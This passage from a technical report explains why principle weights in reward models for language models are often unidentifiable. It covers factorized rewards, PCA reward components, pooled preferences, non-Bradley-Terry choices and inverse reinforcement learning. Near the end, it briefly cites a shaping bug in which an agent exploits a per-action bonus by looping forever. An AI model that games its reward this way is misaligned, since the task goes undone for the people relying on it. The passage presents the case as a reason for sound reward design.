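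Abdolali and Gillis's condition relies on people who ignore a principle. With three principles, the columns form a triangle, and at least three people with different weights must lie on each edge, where one weight is zero. These results all assume exact data, but a preference dataset contains only noisy choices. LoRe is not trained to find the smallest volume or people on the edges, so its columns remain ambiguous even if one of the conditions holds. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the same constraint and describes each column as a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality, but the constraint alone doesn't justify this description.

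### Orthogonal directions

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that either the learned scores or the weights tended to become very large during training. They traced this to the invertible-matrix ambiguity and added a penalty on the squared weights, which made training more stable. However, rotating a weight vector doesn't change its length, so the penalty is the same for rotated sets of columns. Requiring orthogonal columns of equal length doesn't remove this ambiguity, because if the helpfulness and harmlessness columns are orthogonal and equal in length, so are their sum and difference.

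Principal component analysis fixes the rotation by picking the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. If no two components have the same variance, they are unique except for their signs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this method to build Decomposed Reward Models in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They subtract the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one, and treat each principal component of these differences as a separate reward.

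These components mostly reflect how responses differ, not what people value. If z is the difference between two embeddings, the analysis depends on the average of zzᵀ. Like d dᵀ in the Fisher information, zzᵀ stays the same when the two responses are swapped. The labels matter only because they affect the average difference, which the method subtracts first. Suppose the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness have zero mean, equal variance and a correlation of −0.6. The components are then the difference and the sum of the two scores, whatever the labellers' weights are.

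Luo and colleagues interpret the components by testing the first 100 on benchmarks. For one small reward model, the same component scored highest on humour, with an accuracy of 0.964, and tied for highest on user-friendliness. Choosing the best of 100 inflates these scores, but the best of 100 random guessers would typically score only about 0.64 on a test with 80 examples. The component is clearly related to humour, but this isn't enough to call it a "humour" principle. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine most of the thousands of components individually.

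The columns can be useful without being meaningful. After adapting to five examples of each attribute, the components from the small model had an average accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a single trained reward. One set of randomly drawn directions reached 0.85. With a larger model, the components again did best, but random directions did only slightly better or slightly worse than the single reward, depending on the sampling method.

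### Sparse weights

Psychologists have long faced the rotation problem in factor analysis, which explains many test scores with a few underlying abilities. Rohe and Zeng (2020) explain in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that if the factors are independent and normally distributed, every rotation of them fits the data equally well. If the factors are independent but sparse, so that each is zero for most people, the standard method varimax can recover them up to sign and order. A factor that is zero more than five sixths of the time is always sparse enough.

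In the earlier example, suppose one person cares only about helpfulness, with weights (2, 0), and another only about harmlessness, with weights (0, 1). On the sum and difference columns, their weights become (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5). A method that favours zero weights would correctly choose the original columns. But if most people care about both principles, the same method could choose the wrong columns. This is plausible, since PRISM participants on average rated safety as important.

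Sparsity can also produce interpretable columns that are not principles. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) trains a set of reward models, or experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. Five annotators found the patterns in what each expert handled significantly more coherent than those of other methods, but the written descriptions of the experts were not significantly better. Some experts are described by a kind of request, such as prompts that ask for legal advice or prompts about cooking or home repairs, rather than by a quality of the response.

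### Named columns

Researchers can name the columns before or after fitting them. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name them afterwards, based on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each column. Some of the names, such as "Informal vs. Formal", matched traits used to simulate the preferences. This is encouraging, but a language model could also give a sensible name to a blend of two traits, so such a name is weak evidence that a column is the right one.

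Naming the dimensions first and then keeping their scores fixed removes the ambiguity, because only the weights are left unknown, as in earlier sections. *From Weights to Words* uses a language model to condense people's reasons for their choices into a few named dimensions, which individual preference models then share.

Fixing only some of the columns is not enough to identify the weights. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made scores for qualities such as safety to the learned ones. Suppose harmlessness is a fixed column and the model learns one more. If it learns helpfulness, person 1's reward is 2 × helpfulness + 1 × harmlessness, so the weight on harmlessness is 1. If it learns the sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, the same reward is 2 × (helpfulness + harmlessness) − 1 × harmlessness, so the weight on harmlessness is −1. The meaning of a weight on a hand-made score therefore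 depends on what the learned columns contain.

A name also doesn't guarantee that a score measures the right thing. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) defines directions for concepts such as confidence by having a language model write pairs of responses that differ in that concept. When two language models received identical instructions for six concepts, the two directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 means the same direction. For repetition the similarity was −0.25, so the two directions partly opposed each other. Directions with different names can also be nearly the same. In a set of eleven concepts, the directions for safety and values had a similarity of 0.98.

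### Separating shared and individual preferences

Eldagla and colleagues avoid interpreting individual columns. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each person's weights into a population term, w̄, and a personal deviation, δ_u:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The weights can be negative. The method reports the shared direction Vw̄ and the personal directions V(w̄ + δ_u), which are the same for every choice of R. The choices alone do not determine how each person's weights divide into w̄ and δ_u, because adding the same vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves those weights unchanged. Penalties on the lengths of Vw̄ and Vδ_u determine the division. In the main analysis of the shared direction, the penalty on Vδ_u was 1,000 times as strong as the penalty on Vw̄, which makes Vw̄ almost equal to the average of the personal directions.

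To check that the method can detect individual preferences, the researchers simulated 60 people with known weights on ten concepts. They all judged responses from the same pool of 1,200 and disagreed on many pairs. The table shows how accurately different reward directions predicted a person's held-out choices in one run.

| Reward direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 0.48 |
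| One direction fitted to everyone | 0.52 |
| Another person's fitted direction | 0.58 |
| The person's own fitted direction | 0.91 |
| The person's true direction | 1.00 |

Averaged over four runs, a person's own direction was 0.40 more accurate than another person's. A version with only one column reached 0.89, so this test is less demanding than it seems. The simulated people may have differed mostly in whether they liked or disliked one blend of concepts. LoRe needed two columns to do as well because its non-negative weights cannot represent opposite tastes with one. Good predictions also did not guarantee the right directions. In a related test, about half of the fitted directions were closer to another person's true direction than to that of the person whose choices were fitted.

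On real data, a person's own direction was about as accurate as another person's, with a difference of about 0.00. The researchers used PRISM and Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries. From Community Alignment, they took 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The pretrained reward model had an accuracy of 0.64 on this dataset and Reward Basis Decomposition reached 0.67, but setting every personal deviation to zero changed the 0.67 by less than 0.001. Neither removing the penalty on deviations nor keeping only people with at least 250 comparisons helped. For 60 new people, the shared direction alone had an accuracy of 0.666, compared with 0.654 after adapting to five of a person's choices and 0.661 after fifty.

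LoRe reached only 0.61 on the same data, although it fitted its training data almost perfectly. Bose and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 71.0% on PRISM, compared with 58.0% for the pretrained model. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted rejected responses differently from chosen ones, with stray brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart without learning any preferences. LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that this bug had affected their results.

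The data did not determine even the shared direction well as a vector. When the researchers fitted it separately to two halves of a group of 941 people from Community Alignment, the two fitted vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. Embedding differences probably vary so little in some directions that the data can hardly determine the reward along them, as with nearly collinear principle scores.

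A further experiment tested whether PRISM has enough data per person to reveal individual preferences. The researchers split people into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction and added this signal to the real embedding differences. Accuracy rose from 0.54 without the signal to 0.83 with it. But even the weaker of the two signals tested was half as long as a typical embedding difference, which in 4,096 dimensions is about 32 times the usual size of a difference along a random direction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about subtler preferences.

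Eldagla and colleagues caution that their null result applies only to what the method can recover from these embeddings and this amount of data. People may still have individual preferences that are weaker or that the embeddings represent differently. This caution fits the PRISM results, where weights estimated from separate halves of each person's conversations had a low correlation that short histories were enough to explain. People made many more comparisons in Community Alignment, so short histories are a less convincing explanation there, but small personal differences could still have gone undetected.

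## When preferences are not one weighted sum

The methods described so far all represent a person's preferences as a weighted sum of scores, whether researchers choose the scores or a model learns them. Fitting software returns weights even when the preferences don't have this form. The weights are then a compromise between choices that no single set of weights can fit, and their meaning depends on which assumption has failed.

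### Choices that no reward can explain

Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up. If labellers choose A over B and B over C with log-odds of 1 each, they must choose A over C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures departures from this rule with a quantity called triangle curl, which is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry model can represent the choices. A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, breaks the rule, but a consistent ranking can break it too. For example, if labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 73% of the time each, the log-odds of A over C are 1 instead of 2.

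AI judges violate an even weaker requirement. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Any single set of rewards implies this if the noise has the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this requirement on seven language models, which compared 50 items in each of four tasks, including jokes and moral dilemmas about a runaway car. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for noise of this kind to explain. They persisted even with the prompt wording and the order of the options fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured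 sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Choices can also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly even if nobody weighed anything to make them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two separate distributions. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning distribution to its probability under the losing one. For example, a developer might skip labelling and use a strong model's responses as winners and a weak model's as losers. A response that the strong model gives 20% of the time and the weak model 5% of the time then gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.4. Weights fitted to this reward would describe how the two models differ. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model may fit poorly if developers produce each winning response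 by editing the losing one, because the two responses are then strongly dependent.

When the model is false, the fit is only the closest approximation to the choices in the dataset. For a linear reward, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives a condition on the fitted weights ŵ:

average of (p − σ(ŵ · d)) d = 0

Here p is the true choice probability for a comparison. The errors in the predicted probabilities must therefore balance out, with more frequent kinds of comparison counting for more.

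The choices of the inconsistent labellers from the beginning of the report imply weights of (2, 1) for d = (1, −0.5) and d = (0, 1), but for d = (1, 0) they choose the more helpful response only 70% of the time instead of the 88% expected under those weights. The table shows the best-fitting weights for three datasets that differ only in how often each comparison appears.

| Share of d = (1, −0.5) | Share of d = (0, 1) | Share of d = (1, 0) | Fitted weights | Ratio |
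|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | (1.35, 0.77) | 1.7 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | (1.71, 0.65) | 2.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | (0.95, 0.62) | 1.5 |

The labellers behave identically in all three rows. None of these ratios is the true one, because no pair of weights describes these labellers.

Reward estimates can converge even when no Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, so convergence alone does not show that the model fits. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices among 16 items, then altered the choice probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model fitted them but the best approximation stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were about as close to this approximation as they were with unaltered data, but the predicted choice probabilities were wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data.

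### A missing principle

Labellers may care about a principle that is not on the researcher's list. Write z for the difference between two responses' scores on the missing principle, and v for its weight. The true reward gap is w · d + vz, but the fitted model contains only ŵ · d. When reward gaps are small, σ(t) is approximately 1/2 + t/4, so the balance condition becomes

average of (w · d + vz − ŵ · d) d = 0

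If the listed difference vectors span the space of weights, solving for ŵ gives

ŵ ≈ w + vb, where b = (average of d dᵀ)⁻¹ (average of zd)

The entries of b are the coefficients from a linear regression of the missing principle's differences on those of the listed principles, with no constant term. Each listed principle's estimated weight is its own weight plus a share of the missing principle's weight, and that share depends on how closely the two principles move together.

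Suppose the listed principles are helpfulness and harmlessness, with true weights of (2, 1), and labellers also give a weight of 2 to directness, which is not listed. In the dataset, a response that is 1 point more harmless is always 0.75 points less direct, because cautious responses hedge. Differences in helpfulness are unrelated to directness, so b = (0, −0.75), and the fitted weight on harmlessness is 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5. This negative weight wrongly suggests that labellers dislike harmlessness.

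The choices would not reveal this mistake, because when the relationship between the scores is exact, weights of (2, −0.5) reproduce every choice probability. The weights give wrong predictions for new responses that break this relationship. If a developer makes a response 1 point more harmless and keeps it equally direct and helpful, labellers will choose the new version 73% of the time, but the fitted weights predict 38%.

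A missing principle affects the recovered weights even when it is unrelated to the listed ones. Suppose the two responses in every comparison differ by one full point in directness, and each is equally likely to be the more direct one, whatever the other scores. Directness then adds 2 to the reward gap half the time and subtracts 2 the other half. For d = (0, 1), the choice probability is 95% when directness adds 2 and 27% when it subtracts 2, which averages 61%. For d = (1, −0.5), the average is 67%. Solving for the weights from these averages gives (0.95, 0.45), about half their true size, although their ratio is still close to 2.

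Leaving a principle out of the model has an effect similar to a higher choice temperature, but we could distinguish the two by collecting several labels for each pair of responses. When a principle is missing, two pairs with the same difference vector can have different choice probabilities. With only one label per pair, we can't distinguish this variation from noise.

Real datasets probably contain both kinds of omission. In the clinicians' comparisons of medical answers, for example, safety scores and surface features such as length explained many of the same choices. Leaving out either group would shift part of its influence onto the estimated weights of the other.

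### Different ways to combine principles

A list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them. A labeller might add up their scores, follow the most important principle that applies, or reject any response below some level of harmlessness. With a minimum level, the difference vector no longer determines the choice, because a one-point drop in harmlessness may hardly matter from 5 to 4 but may rule a response out from 3 to 2.

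Clifford and colleagues studied this problem in methods that explain a preference dataset with a list of written principles. A language model proposes the principles and votes on which response each one favours in each pair, and a last step turns these votes into a choice. They kept the principles fixed and compared different versions of the last step on 18 combinations of datasets and models. They also tested refined principles, discarding weak candidates early and having the model rewrite mediocre ones using examples of their successes and failures. The table shows average results on held-out comparisons.

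| How to make the choice | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with AI judge, original | Agreement with AI judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge that reads the principles | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Boosted decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |

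The judge and the majority vote therefore made different choices in about a quarter of comparisons, even though both used the same list of principles. The judge's rule could still be a weighted sum. If each vote counts as a score difference of 1, 0 or −1, a majority vote is a linear reward with equal weights, so a judge that weighted the principles unequally would sometimes disagree with it. The judge also read the responses themselves, and could have relied on considerations not on the list.

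A rule that follows the most accurate applicable principle is also a linear reward. With three principles, for example, weights of 4, 2 and 1 let the top principle outweigh the other two together. This rule and the majority vote have very different weights, but they chose the same response 83.4% of the time with the original principles and 85.7% with the refined ones. Their accuracies differed by only 0.6 and 2.1 percentage points respectively, so accuracy at this level is weak evidence about weights.

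Boosted decision trees can represent rules that no weighted sum can, such as counting one principle only when another is satisfied. The trees were no more accurate than the majority vote with refined principles. This is some evidence that the preferences don't follow complicated rules, but the training sets had only 520 to 800 comparisons, which may be too few to learn such rules from 30 principles. None of the methods estimated unequal weights from the data, so the experiment doesn't test how accurate a fitted weighted sum would be.

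The votes also depended on the model. When two models agreed that a principle applied, their votes favoured the same response 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones. When a single model voted twice on the original principles, its votes matched 80.5% of the time, so inconsistency within a model explains much of the disagreement between models but not all. A weight on "gives concrete examples" could therefore change with the model that votes, even if the human choices stay the same.

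The choices did not even determine the list of principles. On PRISM, lists from two models had similar test accuracies, 65.7% and 66.0%, but different content. One emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while the other emphasised inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice.

### Pooling people with different weights

Even if each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled choices of people with different weights generally do not. Suppose half the labellers have weights of (4, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and half have weights of (0, 2). For d = (1, −0.5), the two groups choose A with probabilities of 98% and 27%, so the pooled frequency is 63%. For d = (0, 1), the pooled frequency is 69%. Fitting a single set of weights to these two comparisons gives (0.91, 0.80), whereas the average weights are (2, 1). Helpfulness therefore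 appears to count only slightly more than harmlessness, although its average weight is twice as large. This happens because the group that cares about helpfulness is almost certain to choose A in the first comparison, so the strength of its preference hardly affects the pooled frequency.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous choices in general. They also describe what the usual fit recovers when each response can have any reward. It ranks responses by Borda count, which is the probability that a random labeller prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the dataset contains, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, two equally large groups give three responses these rewards:

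| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Y has the highest average reward. When X and Y are equally common in the dataset, the fit ranks Y above X if Z makes up 2% of the data, but X above Y if Z makes up 4%. The ranking also depends on the temperature. When all three responses are equally common, raising everyone's temperature from 1 to 2 moves Y from below X to above it. For a single person, changing the temperature would only rescale the rewards.

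Pooling can also favour responses that few people like much. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally large groups who judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers a medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but the model fitted to the pooled preferences ranks medium ones first.

### Correlations that pairwise choices cannot reveal

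Developers might want to know which preferences go together as well as the average preference, for example whether people who like response A also tend to like response B. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study this with a probit model, in which each person's utilities for the responses come from a joint normal distribution. They prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give the same pairwise choice probabilities.

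The simplest case is when all responses have the same average utility. Each then beats any other half the time, however their utilities are correlated. Suppose each person likes A and B almost equally, and their liking for C is unrelated. If people choose the best of all three, C wins about half the time, and A and B split the other half. If all three utilities were instead unrelated and equally variable, each response would win a third of the time, even though the pairwise choices would be the same.

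Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations, apart from a common shift and the overall scale. The proof starts by calculating how often people rank three responses in each order. For example, the probability of the order A, B, C is the probability that B beats C minus the probability that B is the best of the three. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that binary labels can make the preferences of different subpopulations impossible to tell apart without further structure or richer feedback.

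A linear reward can supply some of that structure. The impossibility proof allows each response its own average utility, whereas a linear reward uses the same weights for every comparison. Suppose people's weights on a single principle are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and each comparison has normal noise with standard deviation 1. A response that scores 1 point higher on the principle wins 76% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 81% of the time. If everyone had the same weight and a 1-point lead still won 76% of the time, a 2-point lead would win 92% of the time. Pairwise choices can therefore show that weights vary, but only if the noise is normal with the same spread in both comparisons.

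### Separating groups of people

Assuming a small number of groups can also help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, consider two groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model, with their own free score for every item. They prove that pairwise choice probabilities almost always determine both sets of scores if there are at least five items and data on every pair. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn scores would almost never be among them. The choices do not determine which group is which.

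Counting equations and unknowns makes the requirement of five items plausible. With n items, each of the two groups has n − 1 scores after normalisation, and the size of one group is also unknown, so there are 2n − 1 unknowns. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one equation. Four items therefore give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, while five items give 10 equations for 9 unknowns. The five-item result is compatible with that of Shirali and colleagues, who rule out a method that works for every population. The condition requires labellers to compare every pair among five responses to the same prompt, but many language-model datasets have only one comparison per prompt.

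A single AI judge can also behave like a mixture of groups. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of Bradley-Terry models to language models' choices, and the mixtures often predicted held-out choices better than a single set of scores did. The effective number of components ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. The higher estimates are less trustworthy, because in simulations the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five. Labels from a single AI judge therefore may not come from one set of weights.

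Knowing which choices came from the same person makes groups easier to separate. Zhang and colleagues note that many earlier methods require several comparisons from each person or group. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines the simplest form of such data, in which the same person answers the same question twice. The table shows three ways labellers could split evenly between two responses. If labellers with no preference must choose, they pick either response with equal probability.

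| Reason for the even split | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | People abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases. Repeated questions identify the lasting disagreement in the second row, and an option to abstain identifies the lack of preference in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that both are necessary to distinguish the possibilities in general. They count A as 1 and B as −1, and measure lasting disagreement as the variance across people of each person's average answer. This variance is twice the difference between the first two percentages in the table, or 1 for the second row. The proof assumes that a person's two answers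 are independent given their preferences, so if people remember and repeat their first answer, disagreement will look more lasting than it is.

### Priorities about the whole decision rule

Some things people care about depend on a model's responses to several different requests. Someone might want a language model to treat two political parties equally. Whether it should write a satirical poem about one party then depends on what it does when a user requests one about the other. A labeller who compares two responses to the first request cannot express this preference.

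Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several separate priorities, each with its own weight and its own ranking of decision rules, where a decision rule specifies an output for every input. To answer a question about one input, the person considers which output each priority favours under every possible way of handling the other inputs, then combines these verdicts. Some priorities favour one output under half of these possibilities and the other output, by the same amount, under the other half. Flanigan and Si prove that removing such a priority and rescaling the remaining weights leaves the person's choices unchanged up to the temperature.

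Flanigan and Si's main example has two goods and two recipients, one of whom is a relative of the person answering. The egalitarian priority equals 1 if each recipient gets one good and 0 if one of them gets both. The family priority equals the share of goods that go to the relative. The table shows the weighted sum of the two priorities for someone who weights egalitarianism 0.9 and family 0.1. They use this sum to measure how serious a mistake is, but they do not claim that people most prefer the allocation that maximises it.

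| Outcome | Egalitarianism | Family | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to the relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to the other recipient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher asks who should get the first good. Egalitarianism favours the relative by 1 if the second good goes to the other recipient, and favours the other recipient by 1 if the second good goes to the relative. These effects cancel, so only the family priority affects the answer. The same is true for the second good. A researcher who fits these choices would conclude that the person cares only about family, and would give both goods to the relative. The weighted sum for this outcome is 0.10, compared with 0.95 for giving each recipient one good.

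More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because any weight on egalitarianism from 0 to just below 1 fits the choices equally well, even if the researcher knows that the person might be egalitarian. This result depends on the temperature being unknown and on the person giving equal consideration to every way of handling the other good. If the researcher knew the temperature and knew that the weights sum to 1, the weak response to family would suggest that something else mattered. If the person assumed that the relative would get the other good, they would answer differently and reveal some egalitarianism.

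Other priorities do affect the choices, but in a misleading way. Suppose a person wants the relative to get 60% of the goods and the other recipient 40%, and values an outcome at minus the sum of the squared deviations from these shares. Giving each recipient one good has a value of −0.02, giving both to the relative −0.32, and giving both to the other recipient −0.72. For either good, choosing the relative gains 0.70 if the other recipient gets the remaining good, and loses 0.30 if the relative gets it. The average gain is 0.20, so the person tends to favour the relative in both questions. A reward that always favours the relative fits these choices perfectly, but it gives both goods to the relative, which is much further from the shares the person wants than giving one to each.

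### Conflict and indifference

A person may be unable to choose even when every priority concerns a single response. With weights of (2, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness, d = (1, −2) gives a reward gap of 2 − 2 = 0, and so does d = (0.01, −0.02). The Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split in both cases, even though the first comparison involves a serious conflict between the two principles and the second hardly matters.

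Flanigan and Si represent the difference by adding up the evidence for each response separately. The evidence is 2 on each side in the first comparison and 0.02 on each side in the second. A person is indifferent when both totals are small and conflicted when they are large and similar. Such conflict seems to be common. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 of 20 interviews about who should receive a donated kidney.

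They then simulated people who had to choose between candidates with five features, even in comparisons where they were indecisive. If they resolved their indecision by flipping a coin, following their most important decisive feature or picking the candidate most like themselves, the error in the fitted weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. Following the most important decisive feature increased that feature's weight by an average of 0.13, where the weights sum to 1.

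Letting people report indecision made learning much faster. The table shows the total error in the weights after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2, in one setting with moderate indecision.

| Treatment of indecision | Total error in the weights |
|---|---|
| People report it, and the method uses the reports | 0.014 |
| People always choose, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts | 0.16 |
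| People report it, and the method discards those comparisons | 0.34 |

A report of indecision is informative because it shows that the evidence for the two responses is nearly balanced or close to zero, whereas a choice mostly shows which side is stronger. Discarding these reports removes the comparisons closest to balance, and the remaining choices no longer follow the model. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent added almost no information beyond a general report of indecision.

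These gains may be smaller with real people. Flanigan and Si caution that people might report indecision to avoid the effort of deciding. Their method also picked the most informative question at each step, and randomly chosen questions might produce fewer useful reports.

### How well a linear summary predicts

A linear reward may predict choices well even if its weights are wrong. In the earlier example with three inconsistent comparisons, all three sets of fitted weights favoured, in every comparison, the response that most labellers preferred. In the PRISM study of individual weights, a more flexible model was only slightly more accurate than the linear one.

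Flanigan and Si's simulations support this defence but also show its limits. Flanigan and Si used the fitted weights to choose the best of five candidates and measured how much value these choices lost. The average loss in the table is a share of the typical difference in value between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the largest loss from a single mistake, relative to the largest possible difference.

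| How people resolve indecision | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is small because moderately wrong weights mostly change the choice between candidates of nearly equal value, so a wrong choice loses little value. The worst-case loss comes from unusual sets of candidates that differ most on the features with the wrong weights.

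A linear reward can also predict less accurately when the comparisons differ from those it was trained on. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear rewards on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, using the same embeddings, and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts labelled by another reward model. The reward trained on UltraFeedback was 82.2% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the one trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and 74.8% for the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Differences between the labellers may explain part of the gap. But the two safety datasets also varied less along the directions that mattered in the test, so their comparisons left more of the relevant reward undetermined.

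## Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, such as the route a driver takes or the steps a programmer follows to fix a bug. Researchers have worked out which rewards could explain the same behaviour, and some of their theorems also apply to pairwise comparisons. Most of the results concern tasks with several steps, which add an ambiguity because someone may value a step for its own sake or for what it leads to.

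### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a next state that may be random, and receives a reward. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every earlier step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

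Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. It can answer immediately and get a reward of 2. It can also read the code first, which has a reward of −1 because it takes time, and then give a better answer for a reward of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, reading first has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so it is optimal. An observer who sees the agent read first every time can infer only that reading first has at least as high a return as answering immediately.

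Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified this kind of ambiguity as a key difficulty. In the most extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy has the same return and is optimal. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012), Ng and Russell chose the reward that made the observed policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. Like a penalty on large weights, this rule selects one reward even when many fit the data.

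Noisy behaviour is more informative. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such an agent sometimes takes each action, but takes better ones more often. At temperature 1, the coding agent would read first with probability σ(3.5 − 2), or 0.82. If the reward were zero everywhere, this probability would be one half, so the observer can rule out that reward.

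However, 0.82 gives only one equation, and there are three unknown rewards. In general, a task with n states and k actions in each state has nk rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that these unknowns correspond to the values of the states, where a state's value is the most the agent can expect to obtain from that point on, including the bonus. For any values v that the observer assumes, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy π:

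r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

If the observer assumes that every value is zero, each reward is the temperature times the logarithm of the action's probability. This assumption describes an agent that ignores the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make it.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with a potential of zero for any state that ends the task. It then changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

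new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On a trajectory from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step, discounted once, adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, so the total is γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). With n steps, every intermediate potential cancels in the same way, and the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the trajectory runs to the end of the task, Φ(sₙ) is zero, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all trajectories that start in the same state.

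The table applies shaping to the coding task. The second column of rewards uses a potential of 10 after reading the code and 0 at the start. The third column contains the short-sighted agent's rewards, which correspond to potentials of 5 after reading and 3.70 at the start.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward | Short-sighted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | −1 | 8 | −0.20 |
| Answer after reading | 5 | −5 | 0 |
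| Answer immediately | 2 | 2 | −1.70 |
| Return from reading first | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.20 |
| Return from answering immediately | 2 | 2 | −1.70 |
| Difference in return | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three rewards predict that the agent reads first 82% of the time, although an observer would conclude from the second column that it loves reading code and hates answering questions about it.

Developers originally used shaping to speed up training by rewarding progress towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive number. They traced some well-known bugs to extra rewards that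 were not potential shaping. For example, an agent that gets a bonus each time it opens a file might open and close the same file forever. With potential shaping, a loop that comes back to state s after n steps adds (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s) to the return, which is a loss if the potential Φ(s) is positive.

### When ambiguity matters

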